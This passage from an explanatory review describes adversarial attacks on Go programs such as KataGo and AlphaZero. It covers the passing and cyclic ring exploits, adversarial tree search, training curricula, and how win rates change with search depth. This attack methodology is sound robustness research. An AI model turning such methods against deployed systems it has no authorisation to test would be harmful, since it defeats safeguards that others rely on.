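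Success at one amount of search does not guarantee success at another either. Wang and colleagues trained their cyclic adversary against victims with up to 131,072 visits and tested it at 10 million, about 76 times as many. Tseng and colleagues trained six adversaries against victims with no more than 512 visits, and only three of them still won often when the victim had far more. Those three had also had the most training in total, which may be why, but six runs are too few to tell.

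Even a low win rate against a different program can be meaningful. The cyclic adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang points out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be rated about 3245, in the world's top 250. Wang is a weak amateur, yet he beats the adversary. A few percent is therefore enough to show a weakness if the wins come from the same trick, and Wang says they did. The low rate also doesn't show that ELF is much safer than KataGo, because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves throughout.

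This kind of transfer would let an attacker train on one program and then attack a similar one without special access to it. It is the only kind outsiders could hope to use against AlphaGo, and DeepMind would still have to run the old program for them.

If a person can copy the attack, it is a learnable strategy and not one memorised sequence of moves. People can also adjust to an unfamiliar opponent. According to *Human games*, a page on the research project's website, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, whereas the trained adversary won 6% of its games against it at up to 40,000 visits. The settings differ, but the gap suggests that the adversary did poorly in large part because it was inflexible.

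### How visits translate into strength

The claim that an attack beat a superhuman program depends on evidence that the program was superhuman at the tested setting. Nobody has played KataGo against top professionals at every number of visits, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from a chain of comparisons. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points higher than an opponent is expected to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their games.

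The chain starts with ELF OpenGo and its 20 wins over professionals. From these, the team assumes that ELF would win at least 90% of games against the top-ranked human, then rated 3845, which puts it at 4245 or more. Its final version was about 150 points stronger, or 4395, and KataGo's best network from 2019 was roughly its equal. The 2022 KataGo network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against that 2019 network with 1,600 visits, a gap of about 823 points. Giving the 2019 network as much search as ELF had used, 80,000 visits, should add another 834. Subtracting both from 4395 leaves 2738 for the 2022 network without search. Adding the measured gains from search gives the rest:

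| Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (without search) | 2738 | Weak professional |
| 8 | 3063 | Top 500 in the world |
| More than 128 | Above 3845 | Stronger than any human |
| 512 | 4500 | Over 600 points above the top player |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that a KataGo network from December 2023 has a rating of 3951 at only 64 visits, slightly above the highest human rating on record. The threshold for superhuman play seems to lie near 100 visits, and a victim with several thousand is well past it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues were more cautious in their 2022 paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, and described the search their first attack could beat as "near-superhuman".

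Each step in the chain adds uncertainty. A record of 20 wins out of 20 is consistent with a true win rate as low as 83%. The gains from search come from games between KataGo networks, and may not be the same against people. Wang and colleagues also tried to rate the copy of AlphaZero that Timbers and colleagues attacked, which used 800 visits. Starting from different older programs and settings, they got 3174, 3419 and 3813, anything from the world's top 300 to almost the best human. (A fourth route, through AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, made it slightly stronger than Lee.)

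The largest assumption is that ratings are transitive, and the attacks contradict it. Tseng and colleagues' figures imply a rating of about 5100 for the 2022 network with 4,096 visits. An adversary that beats it 97% of the time would be rated about 5700, making it the strongest Go player in history. Yet novices beat that adversary, so a single rating can't describe its strength. Ratings are more trustworthy for programs that play well against everyone, and ELF's victories over professionals don't depend on ratings. It is therefore reasonable to call KataGo superhuman in ordinary games, even if the exact number of visits required is uncertain.

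### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of what it means for a Go program to withstand such attacks. They call a program human-robust if it never makes a game-losing mistake that a competent person would avoid. A program fails this test if an all-knowing observer could choose a moment to hand its position to a person with ordinary skill at the game, and that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately turn a loss into a win. KataGo fails under the cyclic attack, in which the adversary builds a small group inside a ring of KataGo's stones. An amateur in KataGo's place would capture that group before losing the ring.

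Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games while using no more compute per move than the victim. For a share of one half, it can't exceed the compute used to train the victim, because an identical copy wins half the time. Each successful attack lowers this upper limit. An early version of the cyclic adversary, trained with 4.7% as much compute as KataGo, won 65% of its games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits, so winning half requires at most 4.7%. The real minimum could be much lower, since nobody can try every way of training an adversary.

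The definition closest to the question about AlphaGo is inference-compute robustness, or how fast the victim's results against an adversary improve as the victim searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how fast the victim improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. When Wang and colleagues raised KataGo from 4,096 visits to 10 million, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 72%, a gain of about 460 Elo points for KataGo. Extrapolation from KataGo's ordinary games suggests that the same increase in search should gain it some 1,700 points against a fixed copy, so by this definition KataGo is not very robust to the attack.

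A program can satisfy one definition and fail another. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries tricks a newer KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason. KataGo recovers quickly with more search, but a person would not have given the stones away.

### The dispute over "superhuman"

*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argues that "superhuman" no longer fits, because a strong amateur can beat the best programs. One commenter objects that the winning strategy came from a computer search that used a substantial fraction of the computation needed to train KataGo. With unlimited access to a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and millions of queries, an attacker might find a way to beat Carlsen too, and it would be doubtful whether the attacker deserved the credit. The post's author replies that players have always prepared with computers, friends and books, and that winning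 by knowing something the opponent doesn't counts the same wherever the knowledge came from.

The best argument for keeping the word is KataGo's record. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. But the Carlsen comparison has a weakness, because a human champion who lost twice to the same trick would look for the reason before the third game, while a frozen program would keep losing to it.

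In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Gleave says the team now prefers "typically superhuman", while KataGo's author David Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Either wording fits the evidence better than "superhuman" alone, since KataGo outplays people in ordinary games, but an amateur can beat it with the right plan.

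## How an adversary is trained against an opponent that searches

The adversaries in the robot games learned by trial and error and did no planning. This approach is unlikely to work against KataGo, because a beginner loses every game and gets little hint of what to try next. Wang and colleagues therefore built their adversary like its victim, with a policy head, a value head, tree search and AlphaZero-style training. They changed who the opponent is, which positions the network learns from, and how the search predicts the opponent's replies.

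### Games against a frozen victim

In self-play, the program in training plays both sides. In victim-play, a frozen copy of KataGo takes one of them. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary plays complete games against the victim, using 600 visits for each of its own moves. The victim searches as much as the experimenters allow.
2. The training software saves the positions in which the adversary had to move, along with how its search divided the visits and who eventually won.
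3. The adversary's policy head and value head learn from these records, as AlphaZero's do.
4. The updated network plays the next games.

The adversary is trained only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo instead of exploiting it. About half the positions in each game therefore contribute no training data. Self-play can use both sides' moves because the player being trained makes both.

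The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the 2022 KataGo network, and needs about 1/48 as much arithmetic to evaluate a position. Learning to make KataGo blunder apparently takes much less capacity than learning to play Go well.

The adversary's network starts with random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would break the gray-box rule, and Wang and colleagues also wanted the adversary to explore, but a copy of KataGo might just become a stronger Go player. In a side experiment, they started from an early KataGo network and got a different attack. That adversary beat a modified KataGo that could rarely pass by setting up standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones. It lost to the unmodified KataGo, which could pass freely.

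A randomly initialized network loses nearly every game at first, so it learns very little from the final result alone. KataGo's extra training targets, such as predicting who will own each point, help because even from a lost game, the network can learn which of its stones survived.

### Why ordinary search misleads the adversary

Ordinary MCTS predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is a copy of the program. But in victim-play, an adversary at the start of training would predict KataGo's moves with a nearly random network.

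A trap works only if the opponent answers it badly. An ordinary search picks moves as if the opponent will find any reply that the search itself finds, so it rejects a trap once it finds the correct answer, and better training would not change that.

Suppose the adversary wins if the victim makes the natural reply and loses if the victim makes the one correct reply. The victim's policy head gives the natural reply a probability of 0.95. Once an ordinary search finds the correct reply, it puts the adversary's chance of winning close to 0. If the search instead used the victim's policy head to predict the reply, it would put that chance at 0.95.

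Wang and colleagues' solution is adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS). At the adversary's turns, the search chooses moves by the usual MCTS rule, but at the victim's turns it draws a move from a model of the victim. The values passed back up the tree therefore reflect how this particular victim is likely to play, including its mistakes.

The counting changes as well. Each position *x* in the tree gets a weight:

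w(*x*) = 1 if it is the adversary's turn or the game is over, and 0 if it is the victim's turn.

A move's visit count is the sum of the weights of the positions below it in the search tree, and its mean value is the weighted average of their evaluations. Positions where the victim is to move therefore affect neither number. They are presumably excluded because the adversary's network has trained only on its own turns, so its value head would be unreliable on the victim's turns.

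### Four ways to predict the victim

Wang and colleagues describe four versions of A-MCTS, which differ in how they model the victim:

| Version | How it predicts the victim's reply | Cost of one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| S (sample) | Draws a move from the victim's policy head | One evaluation of the victim's network |
| S++ | Does the same after averaging the policy head over rotations and reflections of the board | Up to eight evaluations |
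| R (recursive) | Runs a search on the victim's behalf | One evaluation for each visit in that search |
| VM (victim model) | Draws a move from an extra network trained to predict the victim | One evaluation, plus the training of the extra network |

Version S models a victim without search almost perfectly, but it doesn't average the policy head over several orientations of the board, as KataGo does when it plays without search. S++ adds this averaging, but it makes little difference. S++ did no better than S against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

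Version S makes its larger error when the victim searches, because search helps the victim avoid some of the mistakes its policy head would make. This prediction error compounds over a long plan. If a trap needs five wrong replies in a row and the policy head makes each with probability 0.95, version S estimates the chance of success at 0.95⁵, or 77%. If search reduces each probability to 0.7, the real chance is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

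Training partly corrects this. The adversary trains against the real victim with the victim's search switched on, so the adversary's value head learns from the actual results. If the victim usually escapes from a certain kind of position, the value head learns to rate such positions low, even though the adversary's search still predicts the wrong replies. This may be why such a crude model of the victim was good enough.

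Version R removes the cause of the error by starting a new search, with the victim's network and settings, whenever the adversary's search reaches one of the victim's turns. The prediction can still be wrong because KataGo's search is partly random. The main drawback is the amount of computation. A 600-visit adversary would need roughly 79 million extra visits per move to fully simulate a victim that uses 131,072 visits.

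The adversary can use less compute by simulating only part of the victim's search. With 100 simulated visits, it needs about 600 × 100 = 60,000 extra visits per move, which is 6% of the search of a victim that uses a million visits.

Wang and colleagues proposed version VM as future work. It would learn to predict the searching victim directly, by fine-tuning a copy of the victim's network on the moves the victim makes against the adversary. During play, it would use about as much compute as version S. Fine-tuning requires the victim's weights, which makes VM a white-box attack. An attacker could train the extra network from random weights instead, but similar imitation in simulated control tasks took tens of millions of timesteps, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to take more.

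### How much a better prediction helps

Wang and colleagues trained both of their main adversaries with version S and used R only in tests. R helped less when the adversary already did well without it. An earlier version of the cyclic adversary, trained against victims with at most 256 visits, won all its test games with R but won fewer with S++. The final version already won so often with S that R could not improve its results against victims with up to 128 visits. They did not test R against stronger victims because fully simulating them would have taken too much computation.

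To see whether a partial simulation helps against deep search, the team went through 50 games between the final adversary and KataGo with a million visits. The adversary had lost nine of them. In five of the nine, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine found that it had been winning by force and then made a mistake, letting KataGo's surrounded group break out. The team took the last winning position from each of these games and gave it to version R with different amounts of simulated search:

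| Simulated victim visits | Positions in which the adversary found a winning move | Approximate extra visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (version S) | 0 of 5 | none |
| 10 | 2 of 5 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 | 6 million |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 | 60 million |

The first 100 simulated visits take little computation and fix three of the five mistakes. Fixing the other two takes more computation than the victim uses. If the adversary had won all five games, its record would have risen from 41 wins out of 50 to 46. That is an upper limit because the team looked only at positions where version S had gone wrong, so the test would miss any mistakes version R makes in positions that S handles correctly.

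The team also ran a test with complete games, which do not have this selection problem. A slightly less trained adversary with 128 visits played KataGo with 8,192 visits, and the team varied how many visits the adversary simulated. Its win rate tended to rise with more simulation, but not at every step. With only 48 games per setting, each win rate is uncertain by up to 14 percentage points either way. The benefit is probably real, but its size is unclear. Wang and colleagues recommend partial simulation, in both training and play, for future attacks on programs that search deeply.

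### The curriculum

An adversary with random weights would never beat the full-strength KataGo, so it would have no wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it on a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents. The adversary starts against an early checkpoint, a copy of KataGo's network saved partway through its training, and moves on to a stronger opponent when its win rate passes a threshold.

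The passing adversary faced six checkpoints, all without search, the first from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. It moved on each time it won more than half its games. The cyclic adversary had a much longer curriculum of 28 stages, with every victim modified so that it could not lose by passing early:

| Stages | Victim | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | Eleven checkpoints without search, from a very early one to the 2022 network | 50% |
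| 12 to 28 | The 2022 network with 2, 4, 8 and more visits, up to 131,072 | 75% |

The number of visits roughly doubles at each stage in the second half. Small steps matter because what the adversary has learned may stop working if the victim changes too much at once. Early in training, an attack that beat the first checkpoint did poorly against the later ones. The finished attack works against the 2022 network and one from the middle of KataGo's training, but not against that first checkpoint. The early stages gave the adversary enough wins to keep learning until it found an attack that worked on the strong versions.

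Searching victims make each training game expensive. Dividing each run's total computing by its number of games gives an average cost per game, in seconds on one V100, the data-centre graphics processor that Wang and colleagues use as their unit:

| Training run | Games | V100 days | Seconds per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing adversary | 92,000 | 20 | 19 |
| Cyclic adversary | 1.01 million | 2,223 | 190 |
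| KataGo, up to the 2022 network | 56.6 million | at least 15,881 | at least 24 |

This is why the cyclic adversary used 14% of KataGo's training compute but played less than 2% as many games. When the victim has fewer than a few hundred visits per move, the adversary's own search uses most of the compute, so doubling the victim's visits adds little. Beyond that, each doubling nearly doubles the compute per game. In the last stage, the victim uses about as many visits per move as in all the earlier stages with search combined.

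The last part of the training improved the adversary only slightly against victims that search a moderate amount. After 1,206 V100 days, or 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, the adversary already won 94% of its games against the modified KataGo with 4,096 visits. After another 1,017 V100 days, it won 95.7%. Most of that extra compute presumably went into games against victims with far more than 4,096 visits, which the later stages were meant to target.

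### A parallel attack on AlphaZero

While Wang and colleagues were working on KataGo, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Alberta developed a very similar method and used it against AlphaZero. They wanted to measure exploitability in large games, including games with hidden information such as poker, by training an opponent to do as well as possible against one fixed program.

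ISMCTS-BR starts by guessing what the opponent can see. In poker, it uses Bayes' rule and the opponent's known policy to calculate how likely each hidden hand is, given the opponent's bets so far, and samples a hand from those probabilities. It then follows the usual search rule at its own turns and the opponent's policy at the opponent's turns. Go has no hidden information, so the search skips the guessing step and is close to version S of A-MCTS. Like version S, it used only AlphaZero's policy head to predict AlphaZero's moves, although AlphaZero itself was searching.

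Timbers and colleagues checked the method on small games where they could calculate the best possible result. It reached 94.9% to 99.9% of the true exploitability against players close to an equilibrium in small versions of the bidding game Goofspiel and the pursuit game Scotland Yard. It was less consistent against simple rule-based players in large poker games. In no-limit Texas hold'em, it reached 99% of the estimated maximum against a player that always calls, but only 77% against one that always raises.

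A trained adversary can miss much of an opponent's weakness. One adversary won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program. Against the original Slumbot, an older technique designed for poker had won at most 763 when it could bet freely, but about 4,000 when researchers allowed it only to check or call until the third betting round. The programs and betting options differed, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the trained adversary seems to have won less than a third of what specialists already knew was possible.

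For Go, Timbers and colleagues used DeepMind's own code to train two versions of AlphaZero as victims. One, AlphaZero MSE, learned to predict the final result of each game, as the original did. The other, AlphaZero TD25, trained its value head on a target taken from 25 steps ahead. Both used 800 visits per move. The adversary trained for 100,000 learning steps, compared with 800,000 for the victims, and used about 128 chips to generate games, compared with 4,000 of an older type for the victims.

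Without a curriculum, the adversary won about 20% of its games against AlphaZero MSE and 40% against AlphaZero TD25. TD25 is the better player, beating MSE in 77% of their games, so an adversary that won by playing good Go should have done worse against it. The higher win rate against TD25 suggests that the adversaries exploited weaknesses specific to their victims, although the two results come from separate training runs. Timbers and colleagues do not describe how the adversaries won or test them against a third player, so they do not show the non-transitivity that Wang and colleagues showed for KataGo.

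They then added a curriculum in which AlphaZero's search grew from 1 visit through 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 to 800. They write that this raised the adversary's win rate to "around 90%" but do not say how much search the victim had. Wang and colleagues read the plotted results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 visits. The 65% figure is safer to use for the searching victim, and it fits the general pattern that search makes an attack harder. On either reading, the adversary won most of its games against AlphaZero with search. The improvement over the earlier 20% and 40% also shows that a weak first attack may reflect the training method more than the victim.

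The strength of this AlphaZero is harder to determine. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information, uses AlphaZero MSE as a comparison and rates it in a tournament with the older Go programs GnuGo and Pachi. AlphaZero with 800 visits rated 1,868 Elo points above Pachi with 10,000. Pachi should then win about one game in 47,000, so nobody could measure the gap by playing the two programs against each other. This is partly why Wang and colleagues' estimates of this AlphaZero's strength range from the world's top 300 to almost the best human.

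The replica is probably faithful to the original. Its developers told Wang and colleagues that they had checked it with two of AlphaZero's creators and that its strength matched the original training runs. The bigger difference is the amount of search. Timbers and colleagues' victim used 800 visits per move, the number AlphaZero uses during training, when it has to play millions of games quickly. With 16,000 visits, the replica gained another 1,040 Elo points. In its published match against AlphaGo Zero, the original had a minute per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate at about 960,000 visits, or 1,200 times as many as the victim used. *Student of Games* tested AlphaZero with up to 60,000 visits, but the adversary's curriculum stopped at 800.

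## Attacks that a little search defeats

The first attack that worked on KataGo exploits the way a game of Go ends. The adversary claims a small corner of the board, leaves the rest to KataGo, and then scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Its corner is enough to win because the weak stones keep KataGo's territory from counting.

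Wang and colleagues' adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 KataGo network playing without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points, but its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and the network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average.

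A neural network can learn to judge these positions correctly. Near the end of the game, the adversary's much smaller network predicted the score with a typical error of under 2 points, compared with about 223 points for KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues suspect KataGo misjudges these positions because they differ so much from those in its self-play games.

According to *Human games*, Tony Wang beat the adversary by 314.5 and 253.5 points on a board with 361 points. Copying the adversary is harder. A novice on the team tried the adversary's plan by hand and failed against KataGo in the experimental settings. The plan worked only against a KataGo bot on the KGS server that had an option turned on to make it pass more readily. The exact placement of the adversary's stones may therefore matter as well as the general plan.

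### How quickly search stops the passing attack

The adversary trained only against victims without search, and a little search was enough to stop it. It won only 15.3% of games against KataGo with 8 visits per move. Simulating KataGo's search raised its win rate to 87.8%, but that fell to 8% when KataGo used 16 visits, and the adversary had no success at 32 or more. Giving the adversary more search did not help against KataGo with 8 visits.

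These figures are much lower than those in the first version of the paper:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate, first version (2022) | Adversary's win rate, final version (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (without search) | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 8 | – | 15.3%, or 87.8% when simulating KataGo's search |
| 16 | – | 8% when simulating KataGo's search |
| 32 | 80%, or over 99% when simulating KataGo's search | No success |
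| 64 | 54% with 4,096 visits of its own, or 49% when simulating KataGo's search | No success |
| 128 | Below 10% | No success |

An abstract that Wang and colleagues presented at a 2022 workshop claimed even more, a win rate above 80% against "near-superhuman" search.

Training does not explain the difference. According to both versions, the adversary trained for about 34 million time steps against a series of victims without search, ending with the same KataGo network. The first version's figure of 0.3% of KataGo's training is a share of time steps, while the 0.13% figure is a share of compute.

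The error more likely came from the early tests against search. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Wang and colleagues' paper, KataGo's author David Wu tried to reproduce the results and found that a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes completely. The commenter had the impression that Wu suspected a bug in the code that runs matches between copies of KataGo. KataGo's release notes, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, describe a change to how the search handles the end of the game under rules that require players to capture dead stones. This may be the same problem, but that is a guess. The final figures agree with Wu's tests and are safer to use.

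It makes sense that search works so well here, because the refutation is only two moves deep. If KataGo passes and the adversary passes in reply, the game ends, and the search uses the actual result instead of the value head's estimate. With very few visits, however, the search may never try the adversary's pass, because the policy head gives it a low probability. An adversary that simulates the search can presumably pick the moments when this happens.

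Much cruder opponents can exploit the same weakness. Wang and colleagues wrote four attacks by hand, with no training at all:

- The edge attack plays random legal moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has room.
- The spiral attack fills the same ring in a fixed anticlockwise order.
- The random attack plays any legal move.
- The mirror attack reflects the opponent's last move across a diagonal of the board.

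The edge attack did best, winning 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network without search. When the hand-written attacks won, they usually won because of komi, so they almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points. An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to the edge and random attacks when it played without search. A strong network can lose to random moves, which shows how specific the weakness is. With 4 visits, both networks became much harder to beat, and none of the four attacks worked well against the 2022 network.

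### The dispute over the scoring

Some LessWrong commenters went further than the Go players who doubted that this was a real exploit, arguing that the experimenters had made KataGo play under rules it had not trained on. KataGo's self-play did use modified Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a player need not capture dead stones inside its own pass-alive territory. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row, and pass-alive territory is roughly the area that such groups securely enclose.

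The modification makes no difference in these games. Gleave explained in a Reddit thread started by xutw21 that the adversary ends the game well before KataGo's territory is pass-alive, so KataGo loses under the modified rules too. One of the LessWrong critics checked the definition and withdrew the objection. Wang and colleagues also switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, including the one that encourages early passing. KataGo lost under rules that were part of its training and settings. Wu estimated that these rules made up between a few percent and 20% of the training data, depending on whether one counts rulesets with small, irrelevant differences.

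A stronger objection is that the attack beat only one component of KataGo, its neural network. In the Reddit discussion of Wang and colleagues' paper, a critic suggested that KataGo's search finds the answer to the trick during training, so it never gets played and the network never learns to recognise it. If so, the attack shows only that a network trained to work with search has gaps when it plays without it. Another participant noted that self-play typically used 1,500 visits per move at the time, and serious matches used millions.

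Gleave accepted that the attack's failure at 128 visits was a weakness. He pointed out that some Go bots play without search, as do AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. He also expected search to reduce the problem without eliminating it, because a search usually stops before the game ends. The passing attack is a poor test of that prediction, since two passes in a row end the game and even a short search can reach that point.

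### A rule against passing too early

Wang and colleagues confirmed that passing was the cause by preventing it. Their pass-alive defence lets KataGo pass only if it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. It also stops KataGo from playing inside that territory, where it would fill its own liberties and could eventually lose the groups. Benson's 1976 algorithm identifies the pass-alive groups. With this defence and no search, KataGo won all 1,600 games against the passing adversary.

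With the defence, KataGo keeps playing after the result is clear, which makes it tedious to play against. Its games against the passing adversary went from an average of 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game.

The defense also creates a weakness in seki, the Go term for a standoff in which whoever tries to capture first loses stones. Normally, both players leave a seki alone and pass at the end of the game. But groups that depend on a seki are not pass-alive, since the opponent could capture them with enough moves in a row. KataGo with this defense therefore has to play in the seki when it runs out of other moves, which destroys its own position. The adversary that started from an early KataGo network won its games this way.

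The defence turned out to be most useful for training new adversaries. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, published by FAR AI, where several of the team worked, it was meant to keep adversaries from getting stuck on the passing trick. Training against defended victims then produced the cyclic attack, which does work against deep search.

### Adding stones to the board

Another attack makes KataGo choose bad moves without relying on the scoring rules, but the attacker has to edit the position. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should have made no difference. They checked whether the program switched to a plainly bad move. In one example, Black can kill a large white group. After the attack adds two irrelevant stones, KataGo with 50 visits saves four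 black stones instead and lets the white group live.

The method needs an automatic way to decide which stones are irrelevant and which moves are bad. Lan and colleagues used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner. On a scale where 0 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win, they required that:

- the added stones change the examiner's estimate by at most 0.1;
- the program's original move costs it at most 0.15, and its new move at least 0.5;
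- the original move is still good after the change, and the new move would have been bad before it.

They also allowed extra stones only inside one player's territory, where people can more easily see that a stone is pointless.

Each game offers about 600,000 altered positions on average, far too many for the examiner. The search therefore works backwards from the end of the game. A stone that would matter late in the game would probably have mattered earlier too, so the search can drop it from all earlier positions. Lan and colleagues also found a quick test for a related attack, which makes the program misjudge who is winning. Let V be the examiner's estimate, *v* the estimate of the program under attack, *s* the original position and *s*′ the altered one. A successful attack needs *v* to be wrong by at least 0.5 in the altered position, while V changes by at most 0.1. It follows that

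|*v*(*s*′) − V(*s*)| ≥ |*v*(*s*′) − V(*s*′)| − |V(*s*) − V(*s*′)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

Computing the left-hand side doesn't require the examiner to evaluate the altered position. This test rules out over 99% of candidates, and the whole method is usually more than 100 times faster than checking every position.

Against programs without search, adding up to two stones produced a bad move in 92% of games for KataGo and 96% to 97% for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a fourth program, CGI. Lan and colleagues then gave KataGo different amounts of search, using 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself:

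| KataGo's visits | Bad move after one added stone | Bad move after up to two | Misjudged winner after up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

Unlike with the passing attack, 10 visits gave no protection, because the correct move often has such a low prior that a short search never tries it. By 50 visits, the attack was clearly harder. The percentages also make the attack look more dangerous than it is in a normal game, because it counts as a success if it finds even one suitable position in a game after checking thousands of candidates.

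Three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and they agreed on the rest after discussion. When the program played without search, they could see that all of its new moves were mistakes. When it used search, they could confirm only 70% as mistakes, because search had already ruled out the most obvious blunders and left subtler ones. The description "a move that even a beginner would reject" therefore doesn't fit all of the program's errors when it searches.

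The main criticism is that these positions would not arise in a real game. The attack adds one move for each side, though one of them may be a pass. Either way, in the altered record KataGo makes a pointless move or passes just before its decision, so Wang and colleagues object that the attacker is controlling the victim.

An experiment by Lan and colleagues supports this objection. They found that the programs rely heavily on the most recent move, so they averaged KataGo's policy over two orderings of the last few moves. When KataGo played without search, this reduced the success rate of attacks that added one stone from 84% to 58%. Part of the original effect therefore came from the misleading move history rather than the stones themselves.

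Lan and colleagues acknowledge they have no systematic way to lead a program into the positions they found. They suggest training an opponent to do it. They don't accept the passing adversary as a solution, because KataGo would win those games if the players removed the dead stones before counting.

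## The attack that still works against deep search

Once KataGo could no longer pass too early, Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against it. Crude hand-written attacks no longer worked, apart from a very occasional win for the mirror attack, but the new adversary learned to make KataGo build a large ring of stones and then to capture the whole ring. This capture takes many moves, whereas a premature pass loses the game almost at once. KataGo still loses to this attack when it searches millions of positions per move.

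### One game, move by move

The team's Go expert analysed a typical win in which the adversary played White against KataGo with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened badly. Before move 10, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90%, and a strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage.

The attack begins at move 20, when the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board as bait. The group forms a shape that Go players call a square four, which is dead by normal standards. The adversary plays most of its other stones near the edge, on the second and third lines, leaving the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects that this helps the attack later, because KataGo can safely ignore several moves in an area where it is already strong.

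From move 74, the adversary uses its seemingly dead stones to build a wall around KataGo's stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, it leads KataGo into joining those stones into a closed ring, with the bait inside and the wall outside. KataGo could still save the ring with a straightforward move that even someone with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, which explains to human players how to carry out the attack, describes KataGo's moves at this stage as small and somewhat slack, like those AlphaGo played when it was far ahead. White's move 189 makes the capture certain, and KataGo never recovers in the remaining 109 moves.

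In most games, KataGo's value head puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. By then the ring has usually been impossible to save for several moves. Sometimes the estimate swings wildly first, as it did during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272 of one randomly chosen game. The adversary's own estimates change more slowly and are less extreme.

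The results are lopsided because the adversary gives up most of the board to get its ring. In the sample games that FAR AI published against KataGo with 4,096 and ten million visits, the adversary won by between 47.5 and 167.5 points and lost by between 127.5 and 282.5. Against KataGo with 8,192 visits, the adversary wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, which are also the only sizes where it builds rings.

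### Win rates as KataGo searches more

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary against the 2022 KataGo network, varying KataGo's amount of search but always giving the adversary 600 visits. The table adds 95% confidence intervals calculated from the numbers of games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
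| 1 (without search) | On | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 1 (without search) | Off | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 4,096 | Off | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1 million | Off | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | Off | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The adversary trained with the passing rule on, but it does at least as well with the rule off. So it is not exploiting the weakness in seki that the rule creates, unlike the adversary that started from an early KataGo network.

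Training stopped at 131,072 visits, so the last two rows test transfer to about 8 and 76 times as much search. The attack survives that change without any retraining. With only 50 games in each row, the difference between 82% and 72% could easily be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large for that. (Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues give the win rate at ten million visits as 76.7%, which is well inside the interval.)

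To finish the games in a reasonable time, the team ran the search in parallel, using 10 threads for a million visits and 1,024 for ten million. Parallel threads choose positions before they have each other's results, so a search with many threads is usually somewhat weaker than a single-threaded one with the same number of visits. This probably weakened KataGo only slightly at ten million visits, because only about one visit in ten thousand was unfinished at any moment. A single-threaded test would have been impractical, since ten million visits already take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search in its games against professionals.

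Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best when it used 128 to 600 visits itself. Searching more than that did not help and may have hurt. The attack seems to depend more on what the adversary's network has learned about KataGo than on careful calculation during the game.

### Why the search misses the danger

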